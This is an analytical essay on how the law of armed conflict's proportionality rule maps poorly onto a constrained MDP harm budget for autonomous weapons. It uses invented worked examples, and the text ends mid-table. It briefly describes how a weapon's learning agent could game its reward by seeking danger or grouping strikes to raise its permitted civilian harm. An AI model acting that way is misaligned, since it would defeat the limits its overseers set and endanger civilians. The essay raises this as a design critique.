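# Military advantage that changes with context, and why a fixed harm budget in a constrained MDP cannot track it

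## The proportionality rule and the constrained MDP

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how the parties to a war may fight. An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if it is expected to kill civilians. Under the proportionality rule, however, the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

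A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions step by step, collecting as much reward as it can while keeping a separate quantity, such as harm, under a limit. The model comes from operations research and control theory. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, when they want an agent to do a job without causing too much damage.

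The proportionality rule and the constrained MDP can both apply to an autonomous weapon system, which the US Department of Defense defined in 2012 as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that people are always involved in such a system, because a designer or an operator has to program it to work within set parameters and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. A limit on civilian harm would be one of those parameters. Someone has to check that limit, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (the treaty that contains the proportionality rule) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

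### The text of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 bans, as indiscriminate, attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching one that fails this test. The duty continues after the decision, since Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

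The Protocol does not define "excessive" numerically or specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. All the numbers in the worked examples here and in later sections are invented to illustrate the mathematics.

The rule also binds states that never joined the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, found that state practice makes it a norm of customary law in both wars between states and civil wars. This matters for the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, and for civil wars, because the treaty provisions written for them (common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II) omit the rule. Lawyers disagree about whether the customary rule is wider than the treaty text and also counts harm to protected people who are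 not civilians. The wider reading would change which harms count toward a weapon's limit, but not the comparison of harm with military advantage.

An attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful. The target must be a military objective, and an attack aimed at civilians is illegal whatever advantage it offers. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to keep incidental harm down, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A harm ceiling in a weapon's software could therefore express only one of several rules, and it would be a mistake to treat any harm below the ceiling as permitted.

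### Harm, advantage, excess

Anyone applying the rule must estimate the harm, assess the advantage, and then judge whether the harm is excessive relative to that advantage. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a Chatham House research paper, gives the fullest account of this process. It draws on consultations with military and government lawyers, humanitarian organisations and academics.

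On her account, harm counts if it would not occur without the attack and if a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen it. She excludes harm that comes from another actor's conduct and does not arise from the attack's physical effects, such as an enemy's execution of prisoners in revenge. The length of the causal chain makes no difference. If a strike on a power station foreseeably stops a water purification plant, and people then fall ill from the water, their illness belongs in the estimate. The weight given to harm depends on its severity and likelihood. For example, everyone can foresee that unexploded bomblets from cluster munitions may injure civilians, but how much this weighs depends on the expected failure rate and on whether the bomblets land in a desert or beside a town. From here on, h(s,a) denotes the incidental harm expected from attack a in situation s.

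The advantage weighed against the harm has to be military. Political or economic benefits do not count, nor does a loss of morale among the enemy's civilians. The advantage also has to be "concrete and direct", which rules out speculative gains, and it counts for less when it is less likely to be achieved. We write m(s,a) for this advantage. It depends heavily on circumstances, so the amount of harm the rule allows changes from one attack to the next.

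The remaining part of the rule is the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage. Gillard calls this probably the most challenging part, because the two have no common unit. Military manuals mostly give examples from the clear extremes. Belgium's course manual gives the bombing of an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city as an example of an excessive attack, and a Canadian manual gives an airstrike on an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing his field as an acceptable one. Even the tanker example is clear only because the reader assumes a small military gain and many civilian deaths.

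In 2005 the Israeli High Court considered a hypothetical sniper firing from his porch. It thought that shooting him would be proportionate even if a neighbour was harmed, but that bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by would not be. The target is the same in both cases and only the harm increases. In 2010 the German Federal Prosecutor considered a NATO airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The prosecutor judged the strike's advantage to be large because it would deny the Taliban the fuel and the use of the tankers as bombs, and would disrupt their regional command for a time. In the prosecutor's view, even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to that advantage. This was an aside in a decision not to prosecute, so it carries limited authority, but the two cases do not provide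 a single permissible number of deaths.

A harm limit based on the wording of the criminal law would be too loose. The Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive". The Protocol's threshold is only "excessive", and Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance has to be large before an attack breaks the rule.

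Armed forces have systematic procedures for estimating harm, called collateral damage estimation, but these procedures don't compare the harm with the military advantage. In Gillard's view, whether the harm is excessive remains a value judgement that the commander must make reasonably and in good faith, and no mechanical formula can make it. If she is right, any inequality between h and m in software is a proxy for that judgement, and someone has to show that it is a good proxy.

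### The reasonable commander

The proportionality rule is forward-looking, comparing "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage. Many states declared on joining the Protocol that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An attacker who knows more than that must use that knowledge too. An attack can therefore be lawful even if it kills far more people than anyone expected, and unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. A constrained MDP also uses expected harm, so it is fairly close to the law in this respect.

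The standard for judging proportionality comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for the wars there in the 1990s. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the trial chamber asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, who used the information at hand sensibly, could have foreseen that the attack would cause excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers have since replaced the reasonable person with a reasonable commander.

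Experts disagree about how objective this standard is. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gisel) reports on a meeting of about twenty experts that the ICRC and Université Laval held in Quebec in 2016. One participant called the standard inherently subjective. Another replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation, and that commanders do not train to make one. A further complaint was that the standard developed in criminal trials of individuals, and one expert wanted to drop the word "commander" from the general rule. Several others wanted to keep it because they thought the right viewpoint was that of someone with military training and experience.

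Experts at the meeting also heard about research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. There may be a wide band of reasonable answers, which makes it hard to copy "the" reasonable commander into software. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment", but adds that in cases of hesitation the interests of the civilian population should prevail. The experts were firmer about responsibility, and said that a party does not reduce its own responsibility for a disproportionate attack by putting an inexperienced commander in a position beyond his abilities. The same presumably applies to a party that hands the decision to badly calibrated software.

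### One attack at a time

The harm and the advantage have to come from the same attack, which can include more than one strike. If destroying one anti-aircraft site is of little use unless the neighbouring sites are destroyed too, the whole set of strikes forms "the attack as a whole", and the attacker weighs all the harm from the set against all the advantage. Gillard insists that a commander may not weigh the advantage of a whole campaign against the deaths from one bomb.

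Beyond such linked strikes, the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, with no running total of harm. In *Kupreškić* (2000), however, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that a series of attacks, each in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, might become unlawful through its cumulative effect. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor resisted the idea, holding that a mere accumulation of lawful attacks does not amount to a crime. Gillard finds little if any support for the chamber's suggestion and thinks that repeated high harm is better evidence of poor precautions. On the prevailing view, the amount of harm a commander has lawfully caused in earlier attacks neither raises nor lowers the amount allowed in the next one.

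### The constrained MDP

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) uses the example of a factory owner with an ageing machine. Each month the owner looks at the machine and decides whether to repair it. The machine's condition is the *state*, s, and the owner's decision is the *action*, a. The probabilities of next month's state depend only on the current state and action, which is why the model is called a "Markov" decision process. A *policy*, π, gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

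Every month also brings two separate amounts. In Varagapriya's version one is a working cost, which the owner wants as low as possible, and the other is an opportunity cost, whose total must stay under a ceiling. With a minus sign in front, the working cost becomes the *reward*, r(s,a), something to maximise. The opportunity cost is the *cost*, c(s,a). The owner's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d .$$

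𝔼_π is the average over all possible futures if the owner follows policy π. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later months count for less, and d is the *budget*.

Suppose the machine starts worn. Running it for a month leaves it worn and costs 1 if it was sound or 5 if it was already worn. Repairing a worn machine takes a month, costs 1, makes it sound, and loses that month's orders, an opportunity cost of 1 unit. Let γ be 0.9. An owner who never repairs pays a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 in working costs and loses no orders. An owner who repairs whenever the machine is worn pays 10 but loses 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 units of orders. If the budget d for lost orders is 3, always repairing a worn machine exceeds it, while never repairing uses none of it. The best policy is to repair a worn machine with a probability of about 0.41 each month, which uses exactly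 3 units and brings the working cost to 27.2.

One more unit of budget would save the owner another 7.6 in working costs, because going from no repairs to constant repairs saves 40 and adds 5.26 units of lost orders. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ, which solution methods typically use directly. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times the amount over budget, while the algorithm adjusts λ until the agent stays within budget. The owner chose the budget, d, and the value of 7.6 followed from d and the machine's behaviour.

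The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a robot that loses 100 points for each collision to explain why a designer might add a separate constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. The robot may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong. With a constraint, the designer states directly how much harm is tolerable. The designer still has to set the limit carefully, because a limit on a discounted sum is on a different scale from a limit on an undiscounted total over one run, which many safety benchmarks use.

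The standard reference for the model is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted the model to set safety limits on agents that learn. The landmark paper *Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Joshua Achiam and colleagues (2017), presented a method for training neural-network policies under such limits. Gan and Mandal, who propose a stricter alternative in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), write that the bound on expected total cost "remains central to modern safe reinforcement learning".

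To apply the model to a weapon, we set the reward to the military advantage m(s,a) and the cost to the incidental harm h(s,a). The state includes the target, the people nearby and the course of the fighting, and d is a fixed budget of expected civilian harm for the whole mission.

The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and prohibits harm that is excessive for the military advantage gained. The constrained MDP instead requires total expected harm over the whole mission to be at most d. Advantage enters only through the reward, where more is always better, and never raises or lowers the limit on harm. Because the limit applies to a total, less harm in one attack can make room for more in another. Gan and Mandal warn that under such a bound, low harm early in a run may offset high harm later, and very harmful runs may average out against less harmful ones. A weapon could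 therefore stay within its budget and still carry out an attack that no reasonable commander would order, or hold back from a lawful one because earlier attacks had used up the budget.

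## What military advantage depends on

To make a weapon's harm limit follow the military advantage, m(s,a), its designers must first list what changes that advantage. They must then include each item in the state, s, because an agent in a constrained MDP can respond only to what its state contains. Sensors can supply some of these items, but others are in a headquarters' plans, which sensors cannot observe.

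### The same target in different circumstances

Schmitt and Thurnher write that judgements of military advantage "are always contextual". In one of their examples, an attacker expects a strike on a command facility to kill five civilians. The strike brings a larger advantage early in the war than when the enemy's forces are in disarray and close to defeat, so five expected deaths that were acceptable at the start of the war may be excessive near its end.

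Schmitt and Thurnher's other cases concern tanks. Destroying a tank far from the front line yields less military advantage than destroying one that is firing effectively on friendly troops. Destroying a tank in a concentration of tanks yields more than destroying the same tank alone, because the concentration poses a greater threat. It also matters whether a tank is heading towards the front line or away from it. They use these cases to argue for harm thresholds that people, and later perhaps software, could adjust.

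A weapon could measure much of this itself. It could track a tank for a minute to find its heading and use a camera to count the vehicles around it. The distance to the front is harder to measure because the weapon needs a current map of the front line. To detect that a tank is firing on friendly troops, it also needs those troops' positions. The stage of the war is harder still, because sensors near the command facility can't show whether the enemy's army is collapsing two hundred kilometres away. An intelligence staff has to judge that and enter it.

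Even this short list produces a large state. Suppose a designer records two stages of the war, three bands of distance from the front, whether the tank is firing, four group sizes and two headings. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations for one type of target, and someone has to be able to state the military advantage in each.

The list is also far from complete. Gisel reports that the experts at the ICRC's Quebec meeting discussed an enemy commander travelling in a taxi with the driver and four other civilians. The advantage of killing the commander would depend on his or her rank, the size of the command, how many similar commanders were in the area, how easily the enemy could find a replacement, and how important the nearby town was. In another scenario, the attacker could cut the electricity to a command post by destroying a power station. The experts wanted to know whether the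 post had generators, whether other posts could take over its work, and whether there was active fighting in the area.

The experts thought that a state's ability to intercept most of the enemy's missiles would rarely make it unlawful for that state to attack the launch pads, even though the pads would be less of a threat to it. If such defences did limit attacks, a state that built shelters and defences for its civilians would lose some of its freedom to attack, and would have less reason to build them.

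Military advantage can depend on who is attacking. The experts considered a raid on a famous fort where 30 to 40 enemy soldiers were resting, far from the front. The attackers expected about a dozen civilian casualties and did not expect to hold the fort for long. One expert saw no military advantage, and another saw a small one. Some of the others pointed out that taking a position from a stronger enemy, even briefly, could be significant for insurgents because it would undermine the enemy's confidence. An advantage table that one army compiled for its own operations might therefore be wrong for an ally fighting a different kind of war.

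### "Concrete and direct"

The ICRC's 1987 *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* is the usual starting point for deciding which gains count as advantage. Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues write there that "concrete and direct" means the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close", and that an attacker should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. They also read "military" narrowly, counting only gaining ground and destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces.

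The experts in Quebec read "military" more broadly. Their examples included diverting enemy rockets, disrupting enemy operations and causing the enemy to expose itself. They agreed that a "concrete" advantage has to be real, definable and quantifiable, but did not think it had to be large. A small advantage could be enough if the attacker expected only minimal damage to property.

Most of them also based the discount for unlikely gains on the word "concrete". Their example was a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in the building under attack. This looks like an ordinary expected value. If the commander's death is worth 6, a 50 per cent chance of it adds 3 to m.

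However, some experts thought that a huge advantage does not count at all if it is extremely unlikely to materialise. A plain expected value has no such cut-off. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a gain worth 10,000 has an expected value of 10, the same as a certain gain of 10, so software that used expected values would allow the same harm for both. To apply this view, the designer has to add a minimum probability below which a possible gain contributes nothing to m, and the law does not specify that minimum.

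The experts disagreed more about the word "direct". One proposed that the advantage should follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others said this misunderstood modern operations, and that commanders look at the whole situation and count any advantage that the attack itself brings about. The experts were similarly divided over when and where the advantage must appear. One wanted it to appear in the short run and in the relevant area. Several others replied that destroying a weapon weakens the enemy immediately, even if the enemy was saving it for later in the war, and that a headquarters hundreds of kilometres behind the front can be as valuable militarily as a target near the front.

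An effect on the morale of enemy forces can count as military advantage, but an effect on civilian morale does not. Some of the experts would count an enemy unit's surrender, provided that the commander reasonably believes the attack will cause it and that it follows directly from the attack.

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions with a *value function*, an estimate of all the reward still to come after an action, however long the chain of events that leads to it. If a designer used it as the advantage estimate, remote gains would raise the harm ceiling even though the proportionality rule excludes them. The designer therefore needs a separate estimate of m that leaves them out.

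### The attack as a whole

Lawyers disagree about how many linked strikes to count together as one attack. When they ratified the Protocol, Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom declared that the relevant advantage is the one anticipated from "the attack as a whole", not only from isolated or particular parts of it. Pilloud and colleagues considered such statements redundant because they thought a concerted attack in many places could only be judged in its entirety.

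Deception is a good argument for counting strikes together. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies attacked bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans believe the landing would come there. Each raid brought little advantage in isolation but was valuable as part of the whole operation. Another argument is practical, since a unit carrying out one part of a coordinated operation usually can't assess the rest.

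One objection is that "the attack as a whole" can be interpreted too broadly. Neuman, whom Gisel cites, argued in 2004 for counting the advantage of the entire military campaign to which the attack belongs. Yoram Dinstein, Gillard and others reject this and insist on a finite operation with defined limits. If the operation is too wide, almost any strike contributes something to it, and the words "concrete and direct" exclude almost nothing.

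The prosecution in the *Galić* case wanted a much narrower frame and asked the Yugoslavia tribunal to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately. The trial chamber did this for at least one incident, the shelling of a football tournament in Dobrinja. The crowd of about 200 included a significant number of soldiers, but also many children. The chamber found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

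The experts in Quebec took a position between these two. They agreed that the attack as a whole must be a finite operation, and one suggestion was to count the advantage of the specific attack but assess it in light of that operation. Some warned against counting the value of military victory itself, since people would probably see victory as outweighing any amount of civilian harm. A designer could easily make this mistake by giving the agent a large reward for winning the battle and then using that reward as m.

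Because of this dispute, somebody has to decide before launch which strikes a weapon's software should treat as one attack. The agent should not decide this itself, because it could then justify a harmful strike by grouping it with a valuable one.

### The safety of one's own forces

Lawyers also disagree about whether the safety of the attacker's own forces is part of the advantage. Australia and New Zealand declared that it is, and Bohrer and Osiel defend this position in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*. An army needs its soldiers to fight, so keeping them alive is a military gain. The gain is larger for a chief of staff than for a private, and larger for a platoon that will shortly be needed for a second operation than for one with nothing further to do. Bohrer and Osiel also argue that without some weight for soldiers' safety, troops could not return fire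 if there was even a chance of harming one civilian. This argument is weaker than it looks, because silencing an enemy gun also weakens the enemy, which everyone counts as an advantage.

Schmitt and Thurnher take the opposite view, which they describe as the more generally accepted one. They hold that an attacker may consider the safety of its forces when deciding which precautions are feasible, but may not count it as part of the military advantage.

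Most of the experts in Quebec thought that whether soldiers' safety counts as military advantage depends on the situation. If a tank is about to shoot at friendly soldiers, destroying it brings a greater advantage and can justify more civilian harm. Many of them would not count soldiers' safety in an operation planned in advance, for two reasons. The soldiers would have been safe without the operation, so their safety is not something it gains. And if their safety did count, a commander could raise the permitted civilian harm by sending more soldiers into danger. A few experts would count preserving forces in every attack, with a weight that depends on the context. One would never count it, because soldiers take on risks that they may not pass to civilians.

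One of the few writers who would generally count the attacker's own safety as military advantage still saw a limit, and illustrated it with NATO's high-altitude bombing in the 1999 Kosovo campaign. Suppose that destroying a target justifies at most five civilian deaths. Flying low would probably kill five civilians and endanger the pilot, while flying high would keep the pilot safe but kill seven. In this writer's view, the attacker may not fly high and justify the two extra deaths by adding the pilot's safety to the value of the target.

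An autonomous weapon may have no pilot, but Schmitt and Thurnher list the survival of the weapon system itself among the unsettled questions about advantage. The experts' worry about manipulation applies especially here, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns more reward. If the machine's survival counted towards m, it could learn to drive into danger to raise the harm ceiling, which would allow attacks that the limit had blocked. A cautious designer would leave the machine's survival out of m and count the safety of friendly troops only when they are under attack.

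The experts also disagreed about whether protecting civilians from the enemy counts as a military advantage. Several said it does, because it is sometimes the whole purpose of an operation. They gave the example of a low-level fighter about to carry out an attack like that of 11 September 2001. His military importance alone would hardly justify any civilian harm. A few others doubted that saving civilians was a "military" advantage, or did not know how to evaluate it. For a weapon that guards a town, m could differ greatly between these two views.

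### The commander's plan

The experts in Quebec agreed that the same attack can offer a different military advantage depending on the operational plan and the commander's intent. This makes the advantage difficult to assess, even with better sensors.

The state has two parts, s = (o, z), where o is everything the weapon's sensors and maps report and z is the commander's plan. Suppose the weapon has found an enemy command post in a city, and o is the same under two possible plans. If friendly troops will assault the city tonight, disabling the post is worth 8, and the commander would accept an expected harm of up to 4. If there is no assault, disabling the post is worth 2, and the commander would accept an expected harm of up to 1.

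If the harm limit depends only on o, it has to be a single number. With a limit of 4, the weapon could carry out an attack with an expected harm of 3 when no assault is coming, which the commander would consider excessive. With a limit of 1, it would not carry out the same attack on the night of the assault. A limit of 2.5 leads to errors under both plans, since the weapon could carry out an attack with an expected harm of 2 when no assault is coming, but not one with an expected harm of 3 on the night of the assault.

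Engineers have a standard model for agents that cannot observe their whole state, called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The agent gives each hidden possibility a probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as observations arrive. For two plans, z₁ and z₂, the rule is

$$P(z_1\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid z_1)\,P(z_1)}{P(o\mid z_1)\,P(z_1)+P(o\mid z_2)\,P(z_2)} .$$

If the sensors would report the same thing under either plan, then P(o | z₁) equals P(o | z₂). The two terms cancel and leave P(z₁ | o) = P(z₁), so the observation does not change the probability the weapon assigns to either plan. The weapon could learn which plan is in effect only if the plan left traces the sensors could detect, such as friendly troops gathering for the assault.

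Headquarters could enter the plan as part of the state at launch and send an update whenever the plan changes. This works as long as the communications link works and somebody remembers to send the update. Some plans are also secret. The value of bombing a bridge in the Pas de Calais came from a deception, and an army would have good reason not to store such a plan in a machine the enemy might capture.

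The designer could instead use the lowest limit that any plausible plan would justify, which is 1 in the example. This avoids excessive attacks whichever plan is in force, but the weapon would be of little use on the night of the assault.

The hidden plan also affects the other disputes. If soldiers' safety counts toward military advantage, then the value of Bohrer and Osiel's platoon depends on whether its commander has a second operation in mind, which a camera pointed at the platoon cannot show. The experts in Quebec noted that even a human commander at a low level may be less able to judge a strategic advantage than one responsible for the whole theatre of war, who has more information. An autonomous weapon is in a similar position to the low-level commander, because it has only the information about the plan that someone has given it.

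### Two bridges

When several strikes jointly produce an advantage, as with the neighbouring anti-aircraft sites, there is no satisfactory way to divide it among them. The experts in Quebec gave the larger example of air supremacy, which opens up military options that destroying only some of the enemy's aircraft, airfields and radars does not.

A smaller case with invented numbers shows the problem. The enemy can bring reinforcements across a river by either of two bridges. Destroying both stops the reinforcements and gives a military advantage of 10. Destroying only one sends the traffic to the other and gives an advantage of 0.5. Each strike has an expected harm of 2. Suppose a reasonable commander would accept a total harm of 4 for an advantage of 10, but not a harm of 2 for an advantage of 0.5.

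There are at least three ways to give each strike its own value.

| How the strikes are valued | First bridge | Second bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bridge on its own | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal shares of the joint value | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| What each strike adds to the damage already done | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

If the designer values each bridge separately, both strikes look excessive, so the weapon leaves the bridges standing even though the commander would have approved striking both.

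Equal shares allow both strikes, but they also allow only one. An agent that earns 5 for striking the first bridge may then leave for a better target. It has then caused a harm of 2 for a real advantage of 0.5, but recorded an advantage of 5.

The third method fits an MDP most naturally. The state records which bridges are standing, and the reward for each strike is the advantage it adds. An agent that plans ahead can value the two strikes correctly because it maximises the sum of their rewards, 0.5 + 9.5 = 10. But if the harm limit compares each strike's harm with that strike's own advantage, it blocks the first strike, and the agent never reaches the second. A limit that also takes the planned second strike into account could allow both.

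Adding the separate values of strikes can also overstate their joint advantage. In the experts' power station scenario, suppose the command post has no generator and disabling it is worth 8. The attacker can strike the post itself or cut off its electricity. Either strike alone is worth about 8, but both together are still worth about 8, not 16. Software that added the separate values would allow civilian harm for an advantage the attacker already had.

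Strikes can also fail. Suppose the weapon has one shot at each bridge, and each shot succeeds independently with probability 0.8. If it fires both shots whether or not the first succeeds, the expected advantage is 0.64 × 10 for destroying both bridges plus 0.32 × 0.5 for destroying exactly one, or 6.56. The expected harm is 4.

If the first shot misses, the second can destroy only one bridge, so its expected advantage drops to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while its expected harm is still 2. The commander would regard that harm as excessive, so under Article 57(2)(b) the attack has to stop. A weapon that stops after a first miss has an expected advantage of 6.48 and an expected harm of 3.6, so stopping gives up very little advantage and reduces expected civilian harm by a tenth. With equal shares, the software would value the second shot at 0.8 × 5 = 4 whether or not the first had missed, and the weapon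 would fire.

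## What a fixed harm budget gets wrong

Even if the designer has settled all of these questions and the weapon has the correct military advantage, m(s,a), for every attack it could make, with a fixed harm budget, d, it may still carry out excessive attacks and pass up lawful ones. A mission with four targets shows why.

### Four attacks

The weapon comes to four targets in turn, once each, and either attacks or moves on. No attack changes the harm or advantage of another. A toy rule allows at most 0.5 units of harm per unit of advantage, and "lawful" here means only that an attack passes this rule. The ratio and all the figures below are invented.

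| Attack | Harm h | Advantage m | Harm per unit of advantage | Toy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | excessive |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | lawful |
| C | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | lawful |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | excessive |

As before, the reward is the advantage and the cost is the harm. The mission ends after four targets, so we can set γ to 1 for now and count later harm in full. The agent knows which targets are coming.

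This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the knapsack problem as an MDP in the same way, offering one item at each step, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. A constrained MDP limits only average harm, so the agent may also attack a target with some probability, like a hiker who can pack part of an item. *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (2016) gives the standard solution to this fractional problem, which is to take items in order of value per unit of weight until reaching the limit. For the weapon, the order is B (10 units of advantage per unit of harm), C (5), D (1.33) and A (1).

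| Budget d | What the agent attacks | Expected advantage | Errors under the toy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B, and C half the time | 20 | forgoes C half the time |
| 4 | B, and C three times in four | 25 | forgoes C one time in four |
| 5 | B and C | 30 | none |
| 6 | B and C, and D one time in three | 31.3 | attacks D one time in three |
| 9 | all four | 35 | attacks A and D |

With a budget of 9, the weapon can attack every target, so it attacks A and D as well. With a budget of 4, B uses 1 unit and leaves 3, but C needs 4, so the weapon attacks C with a probability of 3/4. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024), a planning algorithm for constrained MDPs, computes such mixtures explicitly. It finds the options whose expected harm lies just below and just above the limit (here 1 for B alone and 5 for B and C together) and mixes them so that the average equals the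 limit, which gives C a probability of (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. Nothing about target C explains why the weapon doesn't attack it in one mission out of four. The other three missions each have an expected harm of 5, which is over the budget, and the average is 4 only because the mission without C has an expected harm of 1.

A budget of 5 gives the right answer only because the two lawful attacks cause a total harm of 5. The policy would have to forgo part of C if the budget were smaller, and would use any excess on D if it were larger.

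The designer could forbid the weapon to exceed the budget on any mission. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, call limits that hold only on average "soft", and study limits that must hold within every run. A hard limit removes the coin toss but makes the weapon's choices stranger. With a hard budget of 4, the weapon does best by attacking only C, for an advantage of 20. It gives up B, even though attacking B causes the least harm for the advantage gained. With a hard budget of 3, the weapon can't attack C, so it attacks A and B, even though the harm from attacking A is excessive.

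Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, makes the same comparison between average and hard budgets for a doctor who orders medical tests. The average-budget optimum is never worse than the hard-budget one, and Bingham gives an upper bound on the gap for tests chosen in advance. For the weapon, the gap is 5 units of advantage at a budget of 4 and zero at a budget of 5. A hard budget is slightly easier for the designer to set, since any value from 5 up to just below 6 gives the right answer.

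### The same budget in a different mission

In a poor mission, d is still 5, but only A and D are available. Their combined harm is 4, so the limit allows both attacks, and the weapon carries them out for a combined advantage of 5. Under the toy rule, it should have attacked neither target.

In a rich mission, the weapon meets three targets like B and three like C. All six attacks are lawful, and together they would bring an advantage of 90 for a harm of 15. Attacking the three Bs uses 3 units of the harm budget and leaves 2, which is enough for half of one C attack on average. The weapon therefore forgoes an average of two and a half of the three C attacks and gains an advantage of 40.

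It may also treat the three Cs differently. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages, that an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a related result for discounted totals. One coin toss is enough in the rich mission too. The weapon could toss the coin at the first C and always refuse the other two, even though the three targets are alike in every legally relevant respect.

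The mistake in the poor mission is more serious. The proportionality rule forbids excessive attacks but doesn't require lawful ones, so the weapon breaks no law by holding back in the rich mission. A commander might even want a limit stricter than the law. But if C is a gun shelling friendly troops, holding back leaves them under fire. Lowering the budget to prevent the attacks on A and D also makes the weapon forgo more lawful attacks elsewhere, and in the poor mission only a budget of zero prevents both attacks completely.

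Researchers commonly use one budget for different tasks. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used a budget of 25 for all but one of its comparison methods across two families of simulated tasks. This is sensible in a benchmark, which is meant to compare methods under equal conditions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that limits on expected total cost are popular partly because they have the same mathematical form as expected total reward. That convenience for engineers is no reason to think such a limit suits the law of armed conflict.

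### One price for harm

The Lagrangian, the standard tool for solving constrained problems, shows where the errors come from. It combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t m(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t h(s_t,a_t)\Big]-d\Big)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(m(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,h(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda d .$$

The last term, λd, is the same whatever the weapon does, so for a given λ, the agent receives m − λh at each step. λ is therefore the amount of advantage needed to offset one unit of harm. Since the attacks in the example are independent, the agent attacks when m is greater than λh, passes when m is smaller, and may do either when the two are equal.

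*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for choosing experiments. Under certain conditions, a limit on expected spending leads to the same optimum as a fixed charge per unit of cost. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) likewise finds that the two constraints in its problem affect the best policy only through their two multipliers.

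The toy rule allows an attack if h is at most 0.5m, or equivalently if m − 2h is at least 0, so it requires a harm penalty of λ = 2. The table gives m − λh for this penalty and for the penalties in the other two missions.

| Attack | λ = 0 (poor mission) | λ = 2 (toy rule) | λ = 5 (rich mission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −11 |

With a harm penalty of 2, the lawful attacks have positive value and the excessive ones have negative value. With a penalty of 0, every attack has positive value. With a penalty of 5, attacking C has zero value, so the agent does equally well whether or not it attacks.

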